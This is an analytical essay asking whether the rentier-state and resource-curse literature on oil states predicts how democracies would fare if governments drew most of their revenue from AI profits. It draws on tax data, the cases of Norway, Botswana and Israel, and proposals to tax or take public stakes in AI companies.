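# Does the rentier-state analogy fit states financed by AI?

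## What is the rentier-state argument, and how has it been applied to AI?

A rentier state gets most of its revenue from rents, classically from abroad, rather than from taxes on its own population. The standard examples are the oil exporters of the Persian Gulf. Political scientists have long argued that such governments are less accountable to their citizens because they need little from them. This argument is one part of the "resource curse", the claim that natural-resource wealth tends to harm growth, government or democracy. Since 2025, several writers on artificial intelligence have applied the argument to an AI-financed state, which would get most of its revenue from AI profits by taxing or owning AI companies. No such state exists yet, so any conclusions about AI are inferred from evidence about oil.

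### The fiscal contract

The rentier-state argument starts from an explanation of why governments that tax people tend to listen to them. Rulers need money, historically most often for war. The people who have the money can hide it, move it or refuse to hand it over, and forcing each of them to pay is expensive. So rulers offer them something in return for willing payment, usually a say over policy or a check on spending, in an exchange called the fiscal contract.

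England is the usual example. Seventeenth-century kings tried to raise money without Parliament, through forced loans and new customs charges, and the quarrel ended in civil war and, in 1688, the overthrow of a second king. Parliament then offered the throne to William and Mary on terms that strengthened Parliament, and taxpayers accepted heavier taxes. France also needed money but reached no such bargain. The king summoned the Estates General in 1789 to deal with a fiscal crisis, and a revolution followed. Even in England, only a small group of elites and large taxpayers gained influence at first.

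In *A note on taxation, development, and representative government*, Bates and Lien (1985) modelled a government that seeks revenue from citizens with different kinds of assets. They argued that such a government may gain by deferring to taxpayers on policy, and that taxpayers may get a better bargain the more easily they can move their assets.

An example with invented numbers shows why. A landowner and a merchant each earn 100 a year and need 50 to stay in business, so the most a ruler can take from either is 50. The landowner cannot move the land, so pays 50 whatever the ruler does. The merchant can move the business to another port at a cost of 10 a year, and will leave if the tax rises above 10. Suppose the ruler offers the merchant a veto over wars that disrupt trade. The merchant values the veto at 25 a year, so will accept a tax of up to 35, and the ruler can collect 25 more than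 before. If being able to fight such wars without the merchant's consent was worth 15 a year to the ruler, the deal leaves the ruler 10 better off. The merchant's net burden is 10 (a tax of 35 less a veto worth 25), the same as the cost of moving. Offering the landowner a veto would raise no extra revenue, because the ruler already takes the full 50, so the landowner gets no say.

Suppose the ruler then strikes oil. The merchant's 25 is still available, and a ruler who wanted as much money as possible would still make the deal. The rentier-state argument works only if rulers value extra money less once they are rich, or if collecting it is more trouble than it is worth. For example, if each coin is now worth half as much to the ruler as before, the merchant's 25 is worth 12.5, which is less than the free hand is worth, so the ruler turns down the deal.

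Bates and Lien drew on the rise of parliaments in Western Europe, and they used their model to help explain both democracy's origins and its limits. The contract benefits people who pay taxes and could stop paying them, and those people need not be the country's citizens.

### Rent and the rentier state

Economic rent is income above what is needed to keep a resource in use. If a barrel of oil costs $15 to produce, including a normal return on investment, and sells for $70, the remaining $55 is rent. Older economists used the word more narrowly, for what Alfred Marshall called "the income derived from the gift of nature" (quoted in Beblawi 1987, *The Rentier State in the Arab World*). AI profits could be rent only in the wider sense, because trained models are made by people.

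Hazem Beblawi, an economist who later became Egypt's prime minister, set four conditions for a rentier state:

- Rents predominate in the economy. Every economy has some, so this is a matter of judgment.
- The rents come from abroad.
- Only a few people generate them, while the majority distribute or use them. A country that lives on foreign tourists does not qualify if most of its people work for the income.
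- The government is the main recipient.

The Arab oil states of the 1980s easily fitted the definition. By Beblawi's figures, oil supplied more than 90 per cent of their budget revenue but employed no more than 2 to 3 per cent of the labour force. The definition has lasted, and a plain-language account from the Belfer Center (2026) keeps three of its elements: the income comes from an external source, it takes little work to produce, and the government receives most of it.

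The condition that rent come from abroad is the hardest for an AI-financed state to meet. An American government living on the profits of American AI companies would draw much of its income from inside the country. Beblawi excluded such cases because a purely internal rent cannot last without a vigorous productive sector at home to pay it, and the state would still need the people who work in that sector. That reason would weaken if machines did most of the producing. An AI-financed state might then have little need for a productive class, as in Beblawi's rentier states, even though its rent was domestic.

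Beblawi argued that citizens who pay almost no tax are "far less demanding" about having a part in government. People in his rentier state have very little political say, but they receive a good deal of money. Kuwait's ruler bought land from notable families at prices that had little to do with the market. Gulf governments gave public jobs to most citizens who wanted one, and provided free or nearly free schools and health care, which Beblawi called usually adequate and sometimes excellent.

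### Three routes from oil to autocracy

Until the turn of the century, the argument that oil hinders democracy rested mostly on studies of single countries in the Middle East, where nearly every government was authoritarian, whether or not it had much oil. In *Does Oil Hinder Democracy?*, Ross (2001) tested the argument on 113 states between 1971 and 1997 and distinguished three ways oil might hinder democracy.

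The "rentier effect" reverses the fiscal contract, because governments with oil money tax lightly and so give people less cause to demand representation. They also spend on patronage, and may use their money to keep independent groups from forming. In the "repression effect", citizens may want democracy as much as anyone, but oil pays for the security forces that stop them. The "modernization effect" does not depend on government action. Economic growth usually brings education and specialised jobs, which help people organise and give them skills to bargain with, but growth from oil may bring neither the education nor the jobs.

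Ross found that relying on oil exports as heavily as Angola, Nigeria or Kuwait lowered a state's score on a ten-point democracy scale by about 1.5 points. As the theory predicts, he found no such effect for exports of food and other farm goods, which employ many people and yield little rent. The effect of oil was smaller in richer countries. In a country of twenty million people, a new oil field worth $10 billion a year was associated with a predicted loss of 0.93 points if income per head was $800, but only 0.16 points if it was $8,000. The states most likely to be financed by AI are richer than both of these examples.

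The tax route got more modest support. States that raised more of their revenue from taxes on goods, incomes and profits were more democratic, and controlling for this reduced the estimated effect of oil by 17 per cent. Taxation, as measured here, therefore accounts for a fairly small part of oil's effect, and its own effect faded within two or three years. The measure also combines taxes on company profits with taxes on people, so it cannot show how a state living on corporate taxes alone would behave, which is the case that matters for AI.

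In a footnote to the same article, Ross reports that the effect of oil was no longer statistically significant when he compared each country with itself over time. Oil states are less democratic than others, but these data do not firmly show that countries became less democratic as their oil income grew. Some of them may be autocratic because of factors that predate the oil.

Kubinec and Milner (2022), in *Taxes in the Time of Revolution*, tested whether individual citizens think the way the theory requires, which cross-country averages do not reveal. They surveyed 5,968 Algerians during the mass protests of 2019. They showed people how much more they would pay for fuel and in sales taxes if they lived in neighbouring Tunisia, which had little oil and had recently become a democracy. Respondents then rated their own government's performance more highly. Richer Algerians became less willing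 to join the protests, and poorer ones more willing. Cheap fuel seems to make those who get the most of it less willing to protest, and may annoy the rest.

### From oil to AI

*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, January 2025) makes the tax argument about AI as one part of a larger case. Kulveit and colleagues hold that economies and states serve human interests largely because they need human participation to run, and that AI could remove this need gradually, without a sudden takeover. States need people to pay taxes and to serve as soldiers and officials. If AI systems come to do much of the work, they will also generate much of the tax revenue, and a government will have less reason to develop its citizens' skills or secure their representation. It would also have less to lose by reducing citizens' power. Elections might continue but matter less. For evidence on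 the fiscal point, Kulveit and colleagues rely on the rentier states themselves, and they conclude that societies "might begin to lose" one of the major drivers of democracy.

The fullest statement of the argument as applied to AI is *The Intelligence Curse*, an essay series that Luke Drago and Rudolf Laine published in April 2025. The title refers to the loss of incentive to invest in people once AI produces the wealth. Drago and Laine argue that states and companies look after ordinary people because people bring in money, through taxes or profits, and because they can threaten those in power, by voting or by revolt. Artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that can do essentially any job a person can, would remove the financial reason. Schools, roads and fair courts pay for themselves today because they make taxpayers more productive, but they would no longer do so if AI did the work.

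Government revenue would then come from companies. Corporate taxes made up 11.5 per cent of revenue in the average OECD country in 2022. According to *The Intelligence Curse*, Norway gets about 30 per cent of its revenue from oil and Saudi Arabia 75 per cent. Drago and Laine's test for whether the curse is taking hold is whether the accounts of rich countries come to look more like those of Norway and Saudi Arabia.

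They argue that those who control AI will face "rentier state-like incentives" because their money no longer depends on the population, though they do not claim that AI is literally a resource. They think the differences between AI and oil make matters worse. Because AI does not run out as oil does, a government has less reason to build up other industries. An AI-financed state also might not need people to run its ministries and army, as oil states still do. They acknowledge that incentives do not settle the outcome, since cultures and institutions are slow to change.

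Beblawi and Ross were explaining why rich rentier governments escape democratic control, but Drago and Laine, in applying the argument to AI, mainly predict neglect, with no schools, welfare or wages. A government can escape democratic control without neglecting its people, as shown by a comparison Drago and Laine quote from the political scientists Ferdinand Eibl and Steffen Hertog. Oman and Equatorial Guinea had similar resource rents per head, and each was ruled by a single autocrat from the 1970s on. In Oman, child mortality fell from 159 per thousand births in 1971 to 9 in 2010. In Equatorial Guinea, infant mortality was still 109. An AI-financed state could thus be generous and unaccountable, so a finding that such states are unaccountable is not evidence that they neglect their people, and vice versa.

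Later writers have not always kept them apart. In March 2026, Irwin, Wu and Barez repeated the rentier argument in *Position* to support a "token tax", a surcharge on the use of AI models. They write that most citizens of Venezuela, Saudi Arabia and Oman live in abject poverty, a claim that is hard to reconcile with Oman's mortality figures.

### Four premises

The prediction about democracy holds only if four things are true. Oil states offer little evidence on whether AI profits will replace taxes on people or whether governments will capture those profits, because that depends on AI companies and tax law. But they are the main evidence on what would happen to politics if both occurred.

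1. **AI profits replace taxes on people.** Wages, and the income and payroll taxes that depend on them, have to shrink as a source of revenue, and AI profits have to be large enough to fill the gap.
2. **The state captures those profits.** Drago and Laine themselves call the AI companies "the new rentiers". If the companies keep most of the rent, or can move it, the logic of Bates and Lien gives the merchant's bargain to them, and the government is left needing taxpayers after all.
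3. **A state that does not need its citizens' taxes stops answering to them.** This is the fiscal contract run backwards. It fails if other things, such as elections or the threat of unrest, are enough to keep a government responsive.
4. **Existing institutions do not prevent this.** Norway was a stable democracy before it found oil and remained one, an exception that Drago and Laine accept but think few countries could copy.

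## Can governments collect AI profits as they collect oil money, and who keeps the rest?

Beblawi set four conditions for a rentier state, and AI comes closest to meeting the one that requires only a small part of the population to generate the rent. A leading AI company employs thousands of people, and if AI systems come to do most of the production, only a small part of the population will generate the profits. AI is further from meeting the other three conditions. AI rents do not predominate in any economy today. They come from abroad only for a country that sells AI to foreigners or owns shares in foreign AI companies. No government is their main recipient, because the companies are mostly private. This last gap matters most, because rent can free a government from depending on its taxpayers only if the government receives it.

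### Why oil is easier to tax

In most countries the state owns the oil in the ground, so a company that wants to extract it must accept the state's terms. Norway taxes petroleum profits at 78 per cent, and companies still drill because they deduct their costs first and cannot move the oil field to a country with lower taxes.

An AI company's most valuable assets are its models and software, whose ownership it can transfer on paper. Irwin and colleagues point out that multinationals avoid tax by transferring such assets to affiliates in low-tax countries. The affiliate then charges the rest of the group for using them, so the group reports the profit in the low-tax country.

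As an illustration, suppose a company earns $100 of taxable profit:

- At Norway's petroleum rate of 78 per cent, the government collects $78.
- At the US federal corporate rate of 21 per cent, it collects $21.
- If the company books 40 per cent of the profit abroad, only $60 is left to tax at 21 per cent, and the government collects $12.60.

The last figure assumes that the home government collects no tax on profit booked abroad. The United States does tax some of it, at a lower rate. Even so, AI companies would have to earn roughly four to six times as much as oil companies in Norway to bring in the same tax revenue. A government could raise its rate, but that would give companies more reason to move their profits.

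Much of the wealth from AI is in higher share prices, which reflect profits that investors expect but companies have not yet earned. Shareholders generally owe no tax on the increase until they sell, so a founder whose stake grows from $1 billion to $10 billion owes nothing on the extra $9 billion before then. Under American law, the gain is never subject to income tax if the founder keeps the shares until death.

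The size of the rent is also uncertain. If several companies sell models of similar quality, competition pushes prices towards cost, and most of the gain goes to users as cheaper services. Some online forum commenters add that AI developers cannot live on rents because they must keep spending to stay ahead. An oil field left untouched for a year keeps most of its value, whereas a model may lose its customers to a better one. Cameron (2026) similarly argues in *Silicon Valley Socialism* that frontier companies reinvest their profits because money paid out as dividends cannot be spent on research.

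This objection holds while the race lasts. Spending that a company needs to stay in business is a cost, so it is not rent, and it reduces taxable profit. But the objection would no longer hold if one developer got far enough ahead to spend less, or if most of its rivals dropped out. The rent might also go to suppliers. If advanced chips are the scarce input, the companies that make them can charge AI developers more, and some of the tax would go to Taiwan and South Korea, where many of the factories are.

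Some parts of the AI business, such as data centres, are hard to move once built. Virginia's lawmakers have approved what appears to be the first US tax tied directly to data centres' electricity use, according to Faivre and Cen (2026) in *Taxing Artificial Intelligence*. They also warn that such taxes may lead companies to seek the lowest rates and move computation offshore. A company will probably pay a moderate tax on an existing data centre rather than move it, but it can build the next one elsewhere. Because chips wear out or become obsolete within years, it faces that choice much sooner than an oil company with a field does. An electricity tax is also a poor way to capture rent, because it takes the same amount per unit of power whether the company makes a profit or a loss.

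Governments could instead tax AI where people use it. Under the token tax that Irwin and colleagues propose, a company that charged a customer $1 would owe 10 cents at a 10 per cent rate. Companies can't move customers abroad as easily as profits, and countries with no AI companies of their own could collect the tax too. But the proposal covers only sales to final consumers, not to other businesses, and companies would probably pass at least part of the tax on to customers. To that extent it would be a tax on people's spending, and the government would still depend on citizens having money to spend. The tax may be the most practical way to tax AI, but it would do little to make a state a rentier.

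### How far states are from being AI-financed

Corporate income tax supplied an average of 11.9 per cent of tax revenue in 2023 across the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries, according to the OECD's *Revenue Statistics 2025* (2025). Personal income tax supplied about twice as much, not counting social security contributions. Across a wider group of 135 jurisdictions, corporate tax averaged 17.3 per cent of tax revenue in 2023, up from 12.3 per cent in 2000, according to OECD data reported in Il Sole 24 Ore's *Tax revenue* (2026).

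Tax data show little sign yet of the shift in revenue that Drago and Laine proposed as a test. The OECD (2025) found that between 2023 and 2024, revenue from personal income tax rose in 28 of the 36 countries with data, and social contributions grew as a share of GDP in 26. Labour income is still the main source of money for pensions, health care and benefits in most countries, although the OECD's *Financing of Social Protection* (2026) describes it as under pressure from ageing populations and possibly from technology that replaces workers.

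The United States has most of the leading AI companies, but its government relies even more heavily on taxing individuals. Based on figures in the Congressional Budget Office's *Monthly Budget Review for April 2026* (2026), individual income and payroll taxes made up 85 per cent of federal receipts from October 2025 to April 2026, and corporate income tax only 6 per cent. The 85 per cent includes some AI money, because employees pay income tax on shares they receive and investors pay it on shares they sell.

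Higher profits have not so far brought the US government more corporate tax. American companies' pre-tax earnings grew by $1.2 trillion, or 30 per cent, in about a year, according to Hindustan Times' *How the AI boom could worsen the rich world's fiscal crunch* (2026). But corporate tax receipts fell by 24 per cent in the first nine months of the 2026 fiscal year, according to The Fiscal Times' *Deficit Nears $1.4 Trillion in Fiscal Year 2026* (2026). A 2025 tax law, which Congress could reverse, probably explains part of the fall because it lets companies deduct the full cost of equipment and domestic research at once.

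Ireland is perhaps the closest example we have to a democracy financed by technology profits. According to the Irish tax authority, corporation tax brought in €23.8 billion in 2023, with ten companies paying roughly half of that, and made up about 27 per cent of tax revenue. Ireland remains a democracy, but it still gets most of its revenue from taxes on people's incomes and spending, so we cannot learn from it what happens when a state no longer depends on those taxes.

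Ireland's dispute over Apple's taxes shows how much deference governments can give companies that can move elsewhere. In 2016 the European Commission ordered Ireland to collect up to €13 billion in unpaid tax from Apple. The Irish government went to court to avoid receiving the money, saying it had to defend its tax system and give businesses certainty, and lost in 2024.

### What AI might do to public budgets

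Governments may run short of money well before AI profits could replace taxes on people. *AI, Automation, and Fiscal Pressure* (Bastani, Graetz and colleagues, 2026) models this for the 27 EU countries, where labour income is taxed at an average of 37 per cent and capital income at 19.6 per cent. Governments therefore lose about 17 cents in tax for each euro that moves from wages to profits.

In the benchmark scenario, AI lets machines take over another 5 per cent of all tasks in the private sector and 2.5 per cent in public services. The economy grows by 12 per cent. Wages rise by 2.8 per cent and capital income by 23 per cent, so tax revenue grows, but more slowly than the economy.

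The effect on the deficit depends mostly on whether governments expand public services. As people get richer, they want more health care and education. The deficit rises by 0.87 percentage points of value added (a measure close to GDP) if governments meet that demand, and falls by 1.54 points if they keep services at today's level. The table gives the change in the deficit under other assumptions, in the same units.

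| Scenario | Services grow with demand | Services stay at today's level |
|---|---|---|
| Smallest advance in automation | +0.16 | −0.25 |
| Benchmark | +0.87 | −1.54 |
| Largest advance in automation | +1.85 | −3.55 |
| Benchmark, but the capital stock cannot grow | +0.47 | −0.34 |
| Benchmark, but foreigners own all the added capital and pay tax at home | +2.9 | +2.9 |
| Benchmark, but foreigners own all the added capital and pay tax where they use it | +0.8 | +0.2 |

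The rows on foreign ownership matter for Europe because most of the leading AI companies are American. If the profits go abroad untaxed, European states pay rent instead of collecting it. Taxing the capital in the country where its owners use it prevents most of this loss.

Bastani and colleagues offer these as scenarios, not forecasts, and the results depend on what governments do with the rest of the budget. If cash benefits such as pensions rose only with prices or wages, governments would save 1.5 to 2.0 points in the benchmark scenario, more than the rise in the deficit. The model also assumes that everyone stays in work. It describes partial automation, whereas Drago and Laine have in mind AI that can do nearly every job.

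The main model leaves out rents. In an extension that includes them, a rise in AI rents as a share of the economy eases pressure on the budget only if governments tax those rents more heavily than ordinary capital income. Norway taxes oil profits this way, but the United States taxes an AI company's profits at the same 21 per cent rate as a supermarket's. Unless governments tax AI rents more heavily, AI is more likely to leave them short of taxpayers than to end their dependence on taxation.

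### Who holds the wealth

The profits that governments do not collect belong to shareholders, but owning shares does not always bring control. Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, sold shares to the public in November 2026. According to an October article in *Fortune*, *Anthropic's dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk...*, a trust elects most of the board, and its trustees may not directly hold the company's stock. On almost everything else, a single share that the seven co-founders hold through a company carries 50.1 per cent of the vote. The founders have each pledged to give away 80 per cent of their equity, and they can do so without losing that vote.

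Charities and governments also own shares in AI companies. When OpenAI restructured in October 2025, its non-profit foundation took about 26 per cent of the company and Microsoft about 27 per cent. State funds from Abu Dhabi, Qatar and Singapore have bought stakes in OpenAI or Anthropic.

Large dividends paid to Abu Dhabi and Qatar by an American AI company would meet Beblawi's conditions for a rentier state better than any AI revenue the US government could collect. The income would come from abroad and go to the state, and almost none of their citizens would work for it. AI might therefore prolong existing rentier states before it creates a new one.

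### Public stakes and wealth taxes

The most ambitious American plan for sharing the wealth is Senator Bernie Sanders's American A.I. Sovereign Wealth Fund Act. It would levy a one-time tax on large AI companies, payable in shares, to give the public a 50 per cent stake. Sanders puts the fund's value at $7 trillion and promises families an annual dividend of 5 per cent. An independent commission would use the fund's votes to block decisions it thought would harm the public.

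Cameron objects that the government cannot keep using its shares to control the companies while selling those shares to raise money. Technology companies pay small dividends, so a 5 per cent payout would mean either selling shares or making the companies pay out money they now reinvest. But a half-owner could press for dividends once the companies' growth slowed, as owners of mature oil companies do. It is harder to answer Cameron's other objection, that the fund would be worth less than $7 trillion once investors knew the government meant to slow the companies down.

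Even taken at face value, the fund would not make the United States a rentier state. A 5 per cent dividend on $7 trillion is $350 billion a year, or about 6 per cent of federal receipts at their 2026 pace. Oil provided a far larger share of government revenue in the Gulf states that Beblawi described.

OpenAI proposed that it and other major AI companies each give the government a smaller stake of 5 per cent. But Cameron cites a later report that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, privately rejected the idea. President Trump, whose administration has taken stakes in as many as thirty companies, said in October 2026 that he might take stakes in AI companies too.

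In November 2026, California's voters rejected Proposition 40, which would have charged billionaires a one-time 5 per cent of most of their wealth, including their stakes in companies. It would have taxed gains on unsold shares, which income tax misses. Opponents said it would drive the wealthy from the state (Kaplow, *California voters defeat billionaire tax proposal that divided Democrats*, 2026), and they outspent supporters by more than ten to one (LAist, *California voters reject Prop 40 billionaire tax*, 2026).

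Voters also passed Proposition 42, which left the owners with more protection than before by barring new taxes on business holdings, intellectual property and financial assets. Yu, Hwang and Kuang (2026) reported in *California billionaires faced down a tax and won new protections* that tech billionaires had put the measure on the ballot and that billionaires gave $159 million to the campaign for it.

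Money may not be the whole explanation. Police and firefighters' unions backed Proposition 42 as a way to protect pensions, and the state's Democratic governor endorsed it. In the same election, voters approved a tax on high incomes (Hwang, Yu and Kuang, 2026, *Tax the rich — sometimes. California voters sent mixed signals with ballot measures*). But an income tax doesn't reach most of a founder's wealth until the founder sells the shares.

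### Private leverage or public dependence

These cases suggest a dilemma over who should own AI companies. If the companies stay private and lightly taxed, governments still need other taxpayers, so they do not become rentiers. But the owners have the bargaining power of Bates and Lien's merchant, and they can also fund political campaigns. If the public owns the companies, private owners lose that leverage, but the state receives the income and needs its citizens less. Some research on oil supports this second worry, finding that the harm to democracy appeared after governments took over the rents.

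The dilemma is real, but it depends less on ownership than on how much of the budget comes from AI and how easily the companies could withdraw that money. A government that took most of its revenue in tax from five private AI companies would depend on those companies and not on its citizens. It would be a rentier state whose rent-payers could threaten to leave, which is arguably worse than either side of the dilemma. By contrast, the income from a 5 per cent stake would barely affect a government's budget.

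It also matters who gets the money first. Sanders's dividend would go to families, so the government would still have to tax people to fund itself, and some of the fiscal contract would survive. But those families would come to rely on a payment that Congress could cut.

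## Why did Norway and Botswana stay democratic, and would other democracies?

Norway and Botswana are exceptions only if resource money usually harms democracy, and political scientists disagree about whether it does. Most of their evidence is about dictatorships that stayed dictatorships. There is much less evidence on whether resource money makes democracies fail, and many of the countries that might one day depend on AI profits are already democracies.

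### Does oil harm democracy at all?

Ross's 2001 comparison of countries left open the possibility that oil states were autocratic for reasons that predated the oil. Haber and Menaldo (2011), in *Do Natural Resources Fuel Authoritarianism?*, tried to address this by comparing each country with itself over a long period. They plotted the histories of 53 countries that relied on oil or minerals. Democracy declined as resource income grew in only eight of them, rose with it in 19, and showed no clear pattern in 26. Their statistical models, which covered 163 countries from 1800 to 2006, also showed no harm to democracy from oil.

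Andersen and Ross (2014), in *The Big Oil Change*, reanalysed the same data and reached a different conclusion. They pointed out that a country's own history cannot show what would have happened to it without oil. Oil states did become more democratic after the mid-1970s, but other countries democratised much more, and a study of oil states alone would not show that difference.

Andersen and Ross also argued that most of those two centuries were irrelevant, because few governments received enough oil rent to fund themselves before the 1970s. Until then, a few Western companies kept most of the rent from oil in poorer countries. Governments then nationalised the industry or forced the companies to accept new contracts. According to one estimate they cite, this raised governments' share of oil profits from 50 per cent in the early 1960s to 98 per cent by 1974.

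The timing fits. Between 1940 and 1980, a dictatorship with oil had a 1.74 per cent chance of becoming a democracy in any given year, almost the same as the 1.67 per cent for one without. Between 1981 and 2002, the annual chance was 1.56 per cent with oil and 3.70 per cent without. At those rates, the chance of becoming a democracy at some point in the 22 years would be 29 per cent with oil and 56 per cent without.

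The size of the effect is less certain, because it depends on the year chosen as the turning point. A large rise in oil income (about $2,600 a person) lowered a country's democracy score over five years by one point out of 100 if the turning point was 1980, and by 4.7 points if it was 1984. Andersen and Ross believe government control of the rent caused the change, but they say they cannot prove it without better data on nationalisation.

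Their reply is convincing about dictatorships since about 1980, but it does not show that oil brings down democracies. Democracy was spreading through Latin America and Eastern Europe in those years, and the gap opened largely because oil-rich dictators resisted it. Andersen and Ross acknowledge that other studies found oil income helped dictatorships survive but had no average effect on democracies.

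### Money that makes governments last

Morrison (2009), in *Oil, Nontax Revenue, and the Redistributional Foundations of Regime Stability*, found that money from sources other than taxes helps democracies survive. Morrison measured this money as government spending minus tax revenue, so it includes income from state companies, foreign aid and borrowing. In 104 countries between 1973 and 2001, governments with more of it were less likely to be replaced by a different kind of regime. An extra $1,000 per person, in 1995 dollars, roughly halved the odds of such a change in the following year. The effect held in both dictatorships and democracies, and was stronger in democracies.

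Morrison argues that dictatorships and democracies face threats from different people. A dictatorship run by the rich risks a revolt by the poor, and non-tax revenue pays for social spending that keeps them quiet. A democracy risks a coup by rich people who resent their taxes, and non-tax revenue lets voters tax them less. The budget data fit this account, since non-tax revenue was associated with higher social spending in dictatorships and lower taxes on elites in democracies.

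If Morrison is right, how a democracy collects AI profits greatly affects its chances of staying democratic. Dividends from shares the state already owned would count as non-tax revenue and might make the democracy safer. A heavy tax on AI companies would fall on some of the richest people in the country, and in Morrison's theory such taxes turn elites against democracy.

The finding is a limited guide to rentier states. Because Morrison's measure includes borrowing, Japan appears to have paid for 28 per cent of its spending without taxes, though nobody would call it a rentier state. A regime also counted as changed only if its score moved by at least three points on a 21-point scale or it came out of a period of transition, so a slow decline might not register. A democracy can also last for decades while its government becomes less responsive to voters.

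### Countries that were democratic first

Masi and Ricciuti (2019), in *The heterogeneous effect of oil discoveries on democracy*, compared each of 12 developing countries with a weighted mix of countries that had no similar oil discoveries, chosen to match its earlier democracy score and economy. Colombia's comparison was 88 per cent Spain, for example, and India's was mostly Japan and Costa Rica. They then tracked what happened after discoveries peaked and new finds became rarer.

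Most of the 12 countries ended up less democratic than their comparisons. Cameroon, for example, scored −4 on a scale from −10 to 10, while its comparison scored 6. Only India and Colombia had been highly democratic before the peak, and neither showed significant harm.

*The Intelligence Curse* cites this study as evidence that most states became less democratic after discovering oil, while established democracies did not. This overstates the results. Some of the countries the study counts as harmed did not become less democratic. Viet Nam's score, for example, stayed the same while the score of its comparison rose. The finding about established democracies is based on only two countries, India and Colombia, and neither was a rentier state. In the years before the peak, resource rents were about 2 per cent of GDP in India and 7 per cent in Colombia.

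Research within a single democracy also suggests that institutions matter. Brazil distributes offshore oil royalties among its municipalities in a way that is close to random. Bhavnani, Fasolin and Lupu (2026), in *Oil Windfalls and a Conditional Political Resource Curse*, found that the money helped sitting politicians win re-election where local institutions were weak. They had predicted this because weak institutions let politicians spend the money on favours for supporters.

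*Why some countries are immune from the resource curse* (Aytaç, Mousseau and Örsün, 2014) attributes the immunity to how people earn their living. In some countries, most people work for or sell to strangers under contracts, so they want courts and officials who treat everyone alike. In others, people depend on a patron who has access to state money, and oil gives the patron at the top more to hand out. In data on 150 countries from 1973 to 2000, Aytaç and colleagues found that resource wealth harmed democracy only where patronage was the norm. If they are right, Norway's protection came partly from its labour market, which AI could change.

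### Norway

Norway had been a stable democracy since it became independent in 1905, with an honest civil service and an active press. It had also had a political dispute over control of its natural resources. In 1906, foreigners owned three-quarters of the waterfalls that industry had developed for power. Some politicians warned that national control would scare off investors, but they lost, as Norway's finance minister recounted in a speech, *Financing change* (Vedum, 2024).

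When companies found oil in 1969, Norway applied the same principle. Parliament decided that most of the profit should go to the public. The government set up a state oil company and later added a special tax, which together with ordinary company tax makes up the 78 per cent rate. In 1990 it created a sovereign wealth fund, a state-owned investment fund, to save the money. Under a rule introduced in 2001, governments can spend only the fund's expected return, now put at 3 per cent a year. The fund held $1.7 trillion in 2024, so they could spend about $51 billion, or roughly $9,000 for each Norwegian. The money goes through the public budget, so parliament votes on it.

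In *Mineral Rents and Social Development in Norway*, Mehlum, Moene and Torvik (2011) argue that broad political representation gave many groups the power to stop a narrow interest from seizing the oil money. It also influenced how the money was spent. Tax cuts would have benefited the rich most, so a majority of voters had reason to prefer public services. Norway has expensive petrol and good hospitals, while many oil-rich autocracies keep petrol cheap to please influential groups and neglect health care.

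Even Norway collected much less of the oil rent than it intended. Oil companies bid up wages and prices at their Norwegian suppliers, then deducted these higher costs from their taxable profits. *The Long Norwegian Boom* (Mork, 2022) estimates that about half the rent between 2000 and 2019 went to private companies and households this way. A special tax on AI profits could lose revenue in the same way, through higher salaries for researchers and higher chip prices.

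### Botswana

Botswana had almost none of Norway's advantages. When it gained independence from Britain in 1966, it was one of the poorest countries in the world, with 12 kilometres of paved road and 22 citizens with university degrees. The mining company De Beers found a large diamond deposit there the following year.

In *An African Success Story: Botswana* (2003), the economists Daron Acemoglu, Simon Johnson and James Robinson trace the country's success to precolonial institutions. Tswana chiefs had long discussed public matters in an open assembly, the kgotla, where men of the community could criticise them. Britain took little interest in the territory and left these institutions largely intact. The new country's leaders also owned a lot of cattle, so secure property rights were in their own interest.

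Seretse Khama, Botswana's first president, was heir to the chieftaincy of the largest Tswana group, whose land contained the first big diamond mine. His government nevertheless transferred mineral rights from the tribes to the nation, which prevented a fight between regions over the money. The government later took a half share in the mining company. Botswana already had elections and a working government by the time diamond income became large. Acemoglu and his co-authors also credit good decisions by Khama and his successor, which other countries cannot count on.

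For decades it was unclear how democratic Botswana was, because the same party won every election. In *Democracy and Development* (2000), Adam Przeworski and colleagues classed the country as a dictatorship because no government there had ever lost power in an election.

That changed in the October 2024 election, when Botswana's ruling party fell from 38 seats in parliament to 4 and the president conceded before the count was complete. Diamonds normally supplied about a third of government revenue, but falling demand had cut sales by roughly half, and more than a quarter of the workforce was unemployed.

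The election is good evidence that Botswana's democracy was real. It also fits the theory that resource money protects whoever is in power, since the ruling party lost only when the diamond money ran short. But voters were also angry about corruption and the party had split, so one election cannot settle how much the diamonds mattered. AI income might not run short as diamond income did, and a ruling party that could always afford to satisfy voters might never have to show that it would accept defeat.

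### Would AI follow the same path?

Norway and Botswana both had limits on their rulers before the money arrived. In Saudi Arabia, by contrast, oil money helped build the modern state, and no elected parliament existed to claim a share of it. Political scientists use the term path dependence for the way a country's existing institutions shape its response to a change.

If path dependence is strong, Norway is a better guide than Saudi Arabia to how AI profits would affect much of the world. The United States, Britain and Japan, for example, established elections, courts and political parties long before AI profits would reach them. But in China and the Gulf, AI money would strengthen governments that are already autocratic.

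Drago and Laine doubt that many countries could copy Norway, and in support they note that by 2024 freedom around the world had declined for 19 years in a row. Their doubt applies less to the survival of existing democracies, which already have much of what Norway had. But path dependence protects a country only if its institutions are still healthy when the money arrives, and the decline in freedom has reached some old democracies too.

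Earlier institutions do not explain every case. Timor-Leste became independent in 2002 after a violent occupation, with weak institutions and heavy dependence on oil, but it still became a stable democracy. Guyana began producing oil in 2019, and its democracy has weakened, but Swenson and Schmoll (2026), in *Ballots over Barrels*, found from interviews and democracy ratings that oil was not the cause. They blame ethnic division and a winner-take-all electoral system.

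### Israel's gas

Israel was an established democracy when companies found large gas fields off its coast in 2009 and 2010. Ariel Paz-Sawicki and Lior Herman studied what followed, using public records and 22 interviews with officials, regulators and industry figures. Paz-Sawicki describes the results in *Can Fossil-Fuel Wealth Weaken Even Strong Democracies?* (2026).

Israel's government raised taxes in 2011 and doubled the public's share of the profits, despite heavy lobbying by the gas industry and pressure from the Obama administration on behalf of an American company. In 2015 the competition commissioner, David Gilo, wanted to break up the gas monopoly, but Prime Minister Benjamin Netanyahu intervened, and the government adopted a plan that left the monopoly with 90 per cent of the gas. Several regulators who opposed the plan lost their posts.

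Paz-Sawicki and Herman identified 32 former public officials who had moved into Israel's gas industry, including three competition commissioners and a former finance and energy minister. Gas owners also had stakes in, or business ties with, the two leading television channels and several newspaper groups. The researchers think the episode made it more normal for politicians to overrule civil servants. In 2023 V-Dem, a research institute that rates democracies, stopped classifying Israel as a liberal democracy.

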